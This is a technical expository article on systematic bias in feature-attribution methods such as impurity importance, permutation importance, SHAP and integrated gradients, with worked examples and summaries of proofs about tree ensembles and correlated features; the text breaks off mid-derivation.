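# Bias in feature-attribution methods for explaining machine learning models

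## What feature attributions compute and what counts as bias

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a machine learning model. An attribution method scores how much each input feature matters, either to the model overall (a global attribution) or to one prediction (a local attribution). For example, a hospital might use a global attribution to learn which blood markers drive its risk model across all patients, and a refused loan applicant might use a local one to learn which entries on the form counted against her. Impurity-based methods score a feature by how much its splits reduce impurity in a tree model, permutation-based methods shuffle a feature's values and measure how much accuracy drops, and gradient-based methods use the derivatives of a neural network. All of them err in predictable directions, and those errors can mislead anyone who uses the explanations to check a model.

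*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common class of method, reported by 70.6%, and together the respondents named 16 different techniques. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The same team used a language model to screen 617 explainability papers from three large conferences, and by its count only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. That count is rough, since a hand check of 25 answers agreed with 88% of them. The missing definitions matter here because calling a score biased requires saying what it should have been.

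### The models

A supervised model is a function learned from examples. Each example pairs the values $x$ of some features (age, income, the brightness of a pixel) with a known outcome $y$. Training searches for a function $f$ whose predictions $f(x)$ are close to the outcomes, as measured by a loss such as the squared error $(y-f(x))^2$.

A decision tree sends each row through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test sits at a node and checks one feature, such as whether age is below 50. Rows that meet the condition go left, and the others go right. Each row ends in a leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. The training algorithm grows the tree from the top. At each node, it tries the available splits and keeps the one that makes outcomes within each resulting group most uniform.

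Single trees are unstable, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of rows, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each node, and the forest averages the trees' outputs. The rows left out of a tree's sample are its out-of-bag data. Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs.

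A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The network's output $f$ is differentiable almost everywhere, so it has a gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

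### The formulas

Impurity importance starts from how mixed the outcomes at a node are. The measure $I$ is the variance when the outcome is a number, and usually the Gini index or the entropy when it is a class. Suppose node $t$ holds $n_t$ training rows and splits into a left child $t_L$ and a right child $t_R$ with $n_L$ and $n_R$ rows. The split lowers the impurity by

$$\Delta(t)=I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n_t}I(t_L)-\frac{n_R}{n_t}I(t_R).$$

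The score of feature $j$ adds up these reductions over every node that splits on $j$, weights each by the share of rows that reach the node, and averages over the $M$ trees. In the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, analyse,

$$\mathrm{Imp}(j)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{t\in T_m,\;t\text{ splits on }j}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t).$$

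For example, if a root node has 100 rows, half with outcome 1 and half with outcome 0, its variance is 0.25. A split on age produces two groups of 50, one with 40 ones and the other with 10. Each group has variance 0.16, so age is credited with the reduction of 0.09. If a later split on income lowers the variance within one of these groups by 0.04, income is credited with half of that, 0.02. Li and colleagues point out that the reduction at a node is never negative, and that the forest computes it on the same rows it used to choose the split.

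Permutation importance needs no access to the inside of the model. One measures the model's loss, shuffles the column of feature $j$ across the rows, and measures the loss again without retraining:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big].$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature, $X_{-j}$ is the other features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the ratio of the two losses, which they call model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss. Leo Breiman's original version, for random forests, computes each tree's score from its out-of-bag rows.

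Shuffling cuts the tie between a feature and the outcome, but it also cuts the feature's ties with the other features. Conditional permutation tries to keep those. It draws $\tilde X_j$ from the values that feature $j$ plausibly takes given the rest of the row, and applies the same formula. A third option is to drop the feature and train again. The leave-one-covariate-out score, in the notation of Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, is

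$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big],$$

with $f_{-j}$ the model trained without feature $j$. This looks like a small change and isn't. The score compares two models, so, as Fisher and colleagues object, it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

Gradient attributions are local. The simplest, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, is the gradient itself, with $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ or its absolute value as the score of input $i$. For an image this yields one number per pixel, and the picture of those numbers is a saliency map. A plain gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the output has levelled off, the derivative is near zero even for the feature that brought the output up to that level. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by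 the value of the input, $x_i\cdot\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients goes further and collects derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof that integrated gradients scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline. The paper's running example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, shows why this property is useful. The plain gradient and gradient times input are both $(1,1)$, so their scores sum to 2 although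 the prediction is 1. Integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which sums to 1.

SHAP belongs to none of these families, though its uses overlap with theirs. It applies Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings, which gives each player the average amount the total rises when they join, taken over all orders in which the players could join. In SHAP the players are the $d$ features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one row and its average prediction. Feature $i$ receives $$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$ where $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A model cannot run with inputs missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires a way to fill them in. The interventional version uses values from the whole dataset regardless of the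 known features, while the observational version uses values that are likely given the known features. The two versions agree only if the features are independent. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so software usually approximates, although a fast exact algorithm exists for tree ensembles. Averaging the absolute scores over many rows gives a global ranking of the features.

### Use, need and association

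People interpret scores like these as answers to at least three questions: which features this fitted model relies on (*use*), which features any good predictor would need (*need*), and which features are associated with the outcome (*association*).

In statistical terms, a feature is associated with the outcome if knowing it alone improves the prediction. It is needed if adding it improves a prediction that already uses all the other features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with a panel of biomarkers. She may want to know which markers are associated with the disease, and also whether she can stop measuring one of them without making her predictions worse. She needs a different number for each question.

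A feature can also be needed without being associated with the outcome. If the outcome is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, neither toss alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A less artificial example is a suppressor, a feature that a good model uses only to remove noise from another feature. Whether a feature is used depends on the particular fitted function, which may omit a needed feature or include an unneeded one. Burk and colleagues add an intermediate target, the reliance on a feature that a training procedure tends to produce over many samples of data.

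Two nearly identical features are enough to make all these answers differ. This example adapts one from Ewald and colleagues. Let $X_1$ be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, let the outcome $Y$ equal $X_1$, and let $X_2$ be a second reading of the same quantity with a small error of variance 0.01. Suppose that training produces the model $f(x)=x_2$. The model is accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.01 on an outcome with variance 1. The right answers are as follows.

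| Question | Measured by | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | permutation importance of the fitted model | 0 | 2.00 |
| Need | rise in the lowest achievable error without the feature | 0.01 | 0 |
| Association | correlation with the outcome | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The fitted model uses only $X_2$, although ideal prediction does not require it. If training had produced $f(x)=x_1$, the entries in the row for use would swap and the other rows would stay the same. Fisher and colleagues warn of this situation, in which equally accurate models may rely on quite different features. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given kind that predict about equally well. Here that range would start at zero for both features, if one tolerates an extra error of 0.01.

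SHAP gives either answer, depending on the version. For a row in which both features equal 1, the interventional scores are 0 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, and the observational scores are one half each. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same difference between the versions using health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Observational SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features in the model.

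Chen and colleagues say that whether that share is a mistake depends on the purpose, and they offer two experiments. In the first, they used loan data, set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average one after another, and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional scores. This result was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model an interventional score equals the change that such a replacement causes. The second experiment is more informative. They took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Spreading credit to correlated features therefore helps someone studying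 the biology but not someone contesting a loan decision.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, are less permissive. They ask that, at minimum, any importance measure give a feature a score of zero exactly when it adds nothing to what the other features already provide. This condition also requires that no feature be an exact function of the others, because two perfect copies would add nothing to each other and both would score zero, however well they predict. They still accept that the treatment of overlap depends on the goal. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information about its price, and an analyst may reasonably want to discount that overlap or leave it in.

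### Attribution bias

Attribution bias is the systematic difference between a score and the quantity that someone takes it to measure. If $\hat\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_j$ the target, then

$$\mathrm{bias}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\phi_j\big]-\theta_j,$$

where the average runs over whatever is random in the procedure: the sample of data, the training run, the shuffles. The target has to come first. In the table above, permutation importance measures use correctly, and as a measure of need it overstates $X_2$ by 2 and understates $X_1$ slightly.

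Researchers often cannot measure bias by subtracting the target from the score. Impurity importance, for example, is in units of outcome variance, and no one has a true value in those units. They therefore test for properties that unbiased scores should have. A feature whose target is zero should score zero on average, features with equal targets should get equal scores, and a feature that matters more should rank higher.

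A small simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues shows that whether a score is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. They drew two features with a correlation of 0.6 and let the outcome depend on only the first. Then they computed SAGE, a global relative of SHAP that divides up a model's predictive performance among the features, with 10,000 samples and 100 repetitions. The second feature scored clearly above zero, which they count as a potential false discovery. If the score is meant to show whether a feature is needed to predict the outcome, this is a bias that more data won't remove, but it isn't a bias if the score is meant to show association, since the second feature does correlate with the outcome.

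Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation but does not remove bias. Permutation scores vary slightly between shuffles of the same column, and forests trained on the same data also differ. Burk and colleagues advise averaging over several shuffles, and they describe confidence intervals based on repeated splits of the data. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, a 2025 paper, reports a simulation that averaged the impurity importance of a random forest over 1,000 runs. When the correlations among the features were uneven, features with no effect of their own still ranked above the features that generated the outcome. A narrow confidence interval around such an average would make the wrong ranking look more reliable.

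Disagreement between methods does not establish bias either. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the integrated gradients attributions from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(0,1)$. Both results are correct because they explain the change in output from different baselines, though how to choose a baseline is itself disputed. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may well be error, but we can't determine from a rank correlation how much, or which method is wrong. Agreement between methods is also only weak evidence that they are unbiased, since they can share a flaw.

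In everyday use, "bias" can also mean unfairness. A lending model that penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods may be biased in this sense, and an attribution that gives neighbourhood a high score describes that model accurately. The attribution itself would be biased if it gave neighbourhood a low score even though the model relied on it. People such as regulators and auditors may use attributions to look for unfairness, and any bias in the attributions then carries over to their results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, applies an attribution-based tool called the Equal Treatment Inspector to four prediction tasks from US census data and compares its results under interventional and observational Shapley values.

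### Where a right answer can come from

To detect attribution bias, a researcher needs some knowledge of the target, and different kinds of evidence provide it in different ways. A proof derives the target from assumptions about the data or the model, so the result is exact but holds only when the assumptions do. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the outcome. This establishes need and association but not use, because the fitted model may have learned a different rule.

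Tests on altered networks check whether an attribution changes when researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers or train the network on random labels, as it should if it reflects the model. These tests have no known correct attribution to compare against. Chaszczewicz cautions that a failure may come from the particular combination of method, network and task, and need not mean that the method ignores the weights everywhere. When researchers plant a feature, such as a watermark that reveals an image's class, that feature is the correct answer, provided they have checked that the model learned to use it. Chaszczewicz also notes that success on data with a known answer need not carry over to the data a user cares about. Real audits use the data that users care about but usually have no known answer, so the closest substitute is the result of an independent investigation of the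 same model.

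## Proofs about impurity importance in tree ensembles

Impurity importance adds up reductions in impurity that are never negative, so chance can raise a feature's score but can't lower it. In 2007, Carolin Strobl and colleagues showed in simulations that the score favours continuous features and features with many categories. Zhou and Hooker confirmed this in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019). A proof for data that mix continuous and categorical features did not appear until 2026.

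### Counting the splits

Take a node with $n$ rows and a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. If the feature is continuous, no two rows share a value, so the training algorithm can sort the rows and cut between any two neighbours. That makes $n-1$ possible splits. If the feature has $K$ categories, a split sends some categories left and the rest right. There are $2^K$ ways to pick the left-hand set, but two of them leave one side empty, and swapping the sides gives the same split. At most

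$$\frac{2^K-2}{2}=2^{K-1}-1$$

different splits remain. A binary feature has 1 and a feature with four categories has 7, while a continuous feature has 999 at a node of 1,000 rows.

Nearly every split lowers the variance a little, even when the outcome is pure noise, because the averages of two groups almost never match exactly. The algorithm tries all the splits and keeps the one with the largest reduction. Suppose each split on an irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. If a feature has seven splits and they are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30%, compared with 5% for a feature with one split.

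In practice, the seven splits are dependent because they regroup the same four categories. But in a large node with equally common categories, the three splits that put two categories on each side are nearly independent, and they alone give a chance of about 14%. The true figure is between 14% and 30%.

The same comparison works for continuous features. A single split on an irrelevant binary feature lowers the variance by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ on average, or 1% of the variance at a node of 100 rows. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, prove that the reduction from the best split on an irrelevant continuous feature eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of this as the number of rows grows. Sorting the rows by an irrelevant feature puts the outcomes in random order, so the running sum of their deviations from the mean is a random walk. The variance reduction from a split depends on how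 far the walk is from zero at that step, relative to the distance expected there. A binary feature allows only one split, whereas a continuous feature allows one at every step, and with enough steps the largest relative distance exceeds any limit.

This growth is very slow. The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, in which the relevant quantity is $2\log\log n$. In units where the average for the binary feature is 1, this is about 3.9 for a thousand rows and 5.3 for a million.

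### When no feature carries a signal

Li and Melikechi's first theorem assumes that the outcome has finite variance and is independent of each feature individually, but allows the features to depend on each other in any way. Under these assumptions, the probability that the root of the tree splits on a continuous feature tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

Their next theorem extends this to whole trees, under stronger conditions. The outcome must be independent of all the features jointly, the trees must have limited depth, and every node that splits must hold at least a fixed fraction of the rows. The probability that any tree in the ensemble splits on a categorical feature then tends to zero, so the continuous features together end up with all the importance, even though no feature helps predict the outcome.

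The theorem is about each feature's share of the total importance. In this setting the raw scores shrink towards zero, since even the split that happens to remove the most variance removes an ever smaller part of it. But software commonly rescales the scores to add up to 1, and a user who sees only the rescaled scores can't tell that the raw total was close to zero.

In the proof, the lucky splits cut a small group of rows off one end of a continuous feature, where a few extreme outcomes can make the group's average look unusual. The small group has too few rows to split again under the theorem's conditions, so the tree keeps cutting rows off the large one.

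Li and Melikechi find no such bias among continuous features. If the features are interchangeable (reordering them leaves their joint distribution the same) and none carries a signal, each of $p$ features has an expected share of $1/p$. In 2013, Gilles Louppe and colleagues studied categorical features in trees that pick the splitting feature at random, and proved that irrelevant features score exactly zero when the data are infinite. The bias arises only with finite data, and choosing the split that reduces impurity most makes it much worse.

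### Where the noise variance goes

A real dataset usually has some signal, and then the noise still has to go somewhere. To see why, multiply the reduction at a node by the node's share of the rows:

$$\frac{n_t}{n}\Delta(t)=\frac{n_t}{n}I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n}I(t_L)-\frac{n_R}{n}I(t_R).$$

Now add this up over all the splits in a tree. A node below the root that splits again appears twice, once with a minus sign as a child and once with a plus sign as a parent, so it cancels. Only the root and the leaves are left:

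$$\sum_j \mathrm{Imp}(j)=I(\text{root})-\sum_{\text{leaves }\ell}\frac{n_\ell}{n}I(\ell).$$

In a fully grown tree, every leaf contains rows with identical outcomes, so the last sum is zero. The features' total importance then equals the whole variance of the outcome in the training data, including noise that no feature can predict.

Li and Melikechi work out who receives it when a continuous feature $X$ and a binary feature $Z$ each add an effect to the outcome, so that $Y=f(X)+g(Z)+\varepsilon$. The two features and the noise $\varepsilon$ are all independent of one another. The theorem assumes fully grown trees, and also that splitting on $Z$ removes more variance than the best single split on $X$. As $n$ grows,

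$$\mathrm{Imp}(Z)\to\mathrm{Var}(g(Z)),\qquad \mathrm{Imp}(X)\to\mathrm{Var}(f(X))+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

Their example is $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, where $X$ is normal with variance 1, $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. $X$ and $Z$ matter equally, since each contributes 1 to a total variance of 3. At the root, splitting on $Z$ removes a variance of 1. The best split on $X$, at zero, removes only $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so the tree splits on $Z$ first. $Z$ is then constant in both branches, so it can't be used again and its score stays at 1. All later splits use $X$, and because the tree keeps growing until no variance is left, $X$ is credited with the remaining 2. The shares tend to 2/3 for $X$ and 1/3 for $Z$.

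The gap widens when outcomes are noisier. In the population, noise adds nothing to either impurity reduction, so it doesn't affect which feature the root splits on. Noise of variance 4 therefore just adds 3 more to the score of $X$.

| Noise variance | Total importance | Credit to $X$ | Credit to $Z$ | Shares of $X$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
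| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 and 1/6 |

These are limits for large $n$, so collecting more data will not make the two features' importance scores equal. The mechanism fits the case that led Li and Melikechi to the problem. In bladder cancer data, disease stage, a three-level feature known to predict survival, often scored below dozens of continuous microRNA measurements.

The extra credit is an error if the score is meant to show how much each feature matters for the outcome. But the high score is accurate as a description of how the trees fitted their training rows, because the trees did split on $X$ to follow the noise in those rows. The theorem therefore establishes a bias with respect to need and association, which are what most people who rank features want to know about, but not with respect to use.

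### Scoring on the training rows

Having many splits to choose from would do little harm if the forest scored the chosen split on other data. Li and colleagues make this precise by rewriting impurity importance. Follow one row down a tree. Its prediction starts at the average outcome of all the tree's training rows, and each split moves it to the average of the smaller group that the row joins. Let $f_{T,k}(x)$ be the sum of the moves at splits on feature $k$ in tree $T$. The importance of feature $k$ in that tree is then

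$$\mathrm{Imp}_T(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{T,k}(x_i)\,y_i,$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ rows that trained the tree. Since the moves average zero over those rows, this is the covariance between the outcome and the part of the prediction that comes from feature $k$. The trouble is that the tree built $f_{T,k}$ out of these same outcomes.

Suppose the outcome is pure noise with mean zero, and the winning split separates a group of rows with average outcome $+0.3$ from an equally large group with average $-0.3$. The feature's score rises by 0.09. On new rows, the outcome would average zero in both groups, so the covariance would be about zero, however many splits the algorithm tried before choosing this one. Choosing among many splits finds a chance pattern, and scoring on the same rows counts that pattern as importance. Even a binary feature, which offers no choice of splits, gains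 a small amount, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ on average, from being scored on the same rows.

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID is only a number in a list, but it differs for every passenger, so it offers as many possible split points as a numerical feature can. When he summed the absolute changes in the predictions, the ID received a sizeable score, and it still did after he shuffled the IDs at random. SHAP values for the same forest also gave the ID a nonzero score, because SHAP divides credit differently but within trees that have already fitted the noise.

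### Deep trees and shallow trees

Li and colleagues start by observing that growing a given tree deeper can raise a feature's score but never lower it, because no impurity reduction is negative. An irrelevant feature should score zero, so extra depth either increases the error in its score or leaves it unchanged. If all the features are irrelevant and the tree is fully grown, their scores sum to the entire sample variance of the outcome.

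Their theorem bounds how large the error can get. Let $G_0(T)$ be the total importance that a tree $T$ gives to irrelevant features. Among all trees with at least $m$ rows in every leaf and a depth of at most $d$, the largest value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_T G_0(T)\Big]\le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $p$ the number of features, and $C$ a constant.

The bound comes from counting the possible nodes. Each node is a box in the space of features, and if boxes containing the same rows are counted as one, there are at most about $(np)^d$ of them. In any one box with $N$ rows, the probability of a chance impurity reduction larger than $\delta$ falls exponentially with $\delta N$. Some of the many boxes will have unusually large reductions by chance, but the largest is still only of order $d\log(np)/m$.

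Small leaves make the bound large. At a fixed depth, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 row to 100 divides the bound by 100, and in practice larger leaves also mean shallower trees. If all features are categorical with a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ becomes $\log p$, because the number of possible cuts no longer grows with the number of rows. This agrees with the count of splits above.

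Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, since the upper bound could be far too pessimistic. When there is no signal and the leaves are not too small, the expected error of the worst tree is at least $\log p/(Cm)$. The dependence on leaf size is therefore real, but $C$ has no stated value, so the bound can't be used to calculate the bias in a particular forest.

The theorem assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, that each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, that the signal is bounded, and that the noise is Gaussian. It covers forests whose trees train on random subsamples, but not the usual kind, whose trees train on rows drawn with replacement. The authors expect the error to be very small if leaves have more than about $\sqrt{n}$ rows, which is 100 rows in a dataset of 10,000. This conflicts with common practice, since Breiman recommended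 deep trees for random forests and most people grow them.

### When the score has a clear meaning

None of this shows what impurity importance would measure if the noise were out of the way. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, gives an answer for one class of models. The outcome must be a sum of separate effects,

$$Y=m_1(X_1)+\dots+m_d(X_d)+\varepsilon,$$

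with continuous effects, independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise. If the trees stop at a fixed depth, so that the leaves fill up with rows as the data grow, the importance of feature $j$ gets as close as one likes to $\mathrm{Var}(m_j(X_j))$, provided that the depth is large enough. For example, if $Y=3X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, the scores approach 9/12 and 1/12. There is no bias here, and a single tree has the same limit as a forest.

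In this class of models, permutation importance has the same target up to a factor of 2. Scornet stresses that the result requires trees that stop early. In fully grown trees, the scores again add up to the signal variance plus the noise variance, and he advises never using those scores to interpret a tree. His theorem doesn't cover binary features, but the same reasoning suggests that stopping early would also equalize the scores of $X$ and $Z$ in Li and Melikechi's example, because splits can't remove much noise when every leaf has many rows.

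With interactions, the meaning becomes unclear even if the data are unlimited. Take $Y=4X_1X_2+\varepsilon$, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The two features play identical roles, so the root may split on either. Suppose that it splits on $X_1$ at one half. The average outcome is 0.5 on one side and 1.5 on the other, and the split removes a variance of 0.25. If the tree then splits both halves on $X_2$, these splits together remove 0.3125. The feature that comes second gets more credit, and a tree that starts with $X_2$ would reverse the scores. (This also means that counting how often a feature appears near the top of the trees is a poor measure of importance when features interact.)

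Correlation between features is a bigger problem. Scornet analyses $Y=X_1+X_2+\alpha X_3+\varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are positively correlated and $X_3$ is independent of both. The root splits on $X_3$ only if its effect is at least twice that of $X_1$ or $X_2$, because a split on either correlated feature also captures part of the other's effect. The sum of the importances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is fixed, but a tree divides it between them arbitrarily. With a correlation of 0.75, one valid tree gives $X_1$ a score of 13/48 (93% of their sum) and $X_2$ a score of 1/48 (7%), and another valid tree reverses these scores, although the two features have equal effects.

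Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees, in the hope that random choices of features will even out the scores. That should work in his two examples because the features are symmetric. When they aren't, it is less clear what the average means. The simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* shows that averaging can produce a bad ranking, since features with no effect ranked highest. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) conclude in *Null importance* that impurity importance does not target any single definition of an irrelevant feature. For example, a forest that splits on two copies of an informative feature gives both a positive score, although either copy could be removed without losing information.

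### Cases without a proof

Li and Melikechi's theorems omit the random sample of rows for each tree and the random subset of features at each node, both of which are standard in random forests. The feature subsets matter for the result about data with no signal. If a node's subset contains only categorical features, the tree has to split on one of them or stop, so the categorical share need not fall all the way to zero. Their experiments with real forests show the same preference for continuous features, so the theorems are probably right about the direction of the bias, though not necessarily about its size.

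They test gradient boosting in experiments but prove no theorem about it. Each boosted tree fits the errors of the earlier trees and is usually shallow, so the argument that a fully grown tree must include all the noise in the importance scores doesn't carry over directly. Some of the noise will still enter the scores, but these proofs don't establish how much or which features it affects.

The theorems also do not cover features with very many categories, such as postcodes or customer numbers. They assume that the number of categories stays fixed as the number of rows grows, but these features gain new values as the data grow. For such features, the argument for a bias is based on the number of possible splits and on simulations.

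The theorem for data with signal covers one continuous and one binary feature, and it applies only when the root splits on the binary one. If the effect of $Z$ in the example were half as large, its variance would be 0.25, the root would split on $X$, and the theorem would no longer apply. Scornet's analysis also does not extend easily to classification, because it assumes the outcome is a sum of effects.

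Correlated features of mixed types are probably the most important omission, because they are so common. For example, a medical dataset may record both whether a patient smokes and how many cigarettes a day. Li and Melikechi allow such dependence only when there is no signal, Li and colleagues assume that irrelevant features are independent of relevant ones, and Scornet's correlated features are both continuous. Presumably the cigarette count gains importance at the expense of the yes-or-no feature, because it offers more places to split and carries much of the same information, but no theorem here establishes this or the size of the effect.

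## Proofs about permutation importance with correlated features

The proofs about split points do not apply to permutation importance, because it does not add up impurity reductions. Its main weakness appears when features are correlated, because shuffling a feature also breaks its correlation with the other features. This is harmless in a linear model, but in a random forest or a neural network it can give a high score to a feature that had no effect on the outcome.

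### Linear models

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove what happens in the linear case. (They later expanded the paper with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019).) Suppose that least squares produces the model $f(x)=\hat\beta_0+\sum_j\hat\beta_jx_j$. Shuffle feature $j$, add up the rise in squared error over the training rows, and average over all possible shuffles. The result is

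$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{VI}_j]=2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,S_j,$$

where $S_j$ adds up the squared distances of the feature's values from their mean. No other feature appears in the formula, so correlation does not enter.

Shuffling feature $j$ changes the prediction for row $i$ by $\hat\beta_j$ times the difference between the old and new values. The rise in squared error is the square of that change, plus a term that multiplies the change by the row's residual. Least-squares residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term averages zero. The factor of 2 arises because the old and new values both vary around the same mean.

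For example, take four rows in which $x_1$ is 1, 2, 3, 4 and $x_2$ is 1, 2, 4, 3, with fitted coefficients of 3 and 1. The squared deviations of each feature sum to 5, so the scores are $2\cdot9\cdot5=90$ and $2\cdot1\cdot5=10$. The two features have a correlation of 0.8. If $x_2$ is instead 2, 4, 1, 3, the correlation is zero, but with the same coefficients the scores are still 90 and 10.

The formula treats the fitted coefficients as fixed. Correlation between features makes those coefficients less stable, so importance rankings can still change from one sample to the next.

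### Rows unlike the training data

Shuffling creates unrealistic rows for a linear model too, but a linear model has the same slope everywhere, while a flexible model's slope can change outside the training data. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so a flexible model's predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates.

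Hooker and Mentch show the consequence with two features. The outcome is $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation parameter of 0.9, and the noise is small. They trained a random forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. The training rows lie close to the diagonal of the unit square from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. After $x_2$ is shuffled, the rows fill the whole square, including two corners that had almost no training data.

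Near the diagonal, $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$, so some trees split on $x_2$, especially at nodes where the random choice of features leaves out $x_1$. This does little harm to predictions for ordinary rows. But suppose the shuffle moves a row with an outcome of about 0.1 from $(0.1,0.1)$ to $(0.1,0.9)$. The right prediction is still 0.1.

Each leaf of a tree covers a rectangle of the square, and a leaf that covers the empty corner must also contain some training rows. In some trees, this leaf runs down the left edge of the square and contains rows near $(0.1,0.1)$, so it predicts about 0.1. In others, it runs along the top edge and contains rows near $(0.9,0.9)$, so it predicts about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.3, and the squared error for this row rises from about 0 to 0.04. Errors like this on many rows give $x_2$ a positive score.

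Neural networks make a different kind of error. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal. This variation increases permutation importance when the loss is squared error, because a prediction that is 0.2 too high and one that is 0.2 too low both add 0.04.

This account of extrapolation is a geometric argument backed by simulation. It attributes the error to the combination of a flexible model and correlated features, but does not bound the error's size. In a simulation with ten features, the same authors found errors large enough to change the ranking.

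### An irrelevant feature and a growing test set

Even for a linear model, permutation importance can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score that more test data will not remove. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) derive this in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* for a model that is trained once and then evaluated on new rows.

Let $w$ be the true weights and $\hat w$ the fitted ones. Feature $j$ is irrelevant, so $w_j=0$, but $\hat w_j$ is rarely exactly zero because the training data are finite. Write $\tilde x_{ij}$ for the shuffled values. Expanding the squared errors gives

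$$\hat m_j=\frac{2\hat w_j}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\tilde x_{ij})\big[x_{i,-j}(w_{-j}-\hat w_{-j})+\varepsilon_i\big],$$

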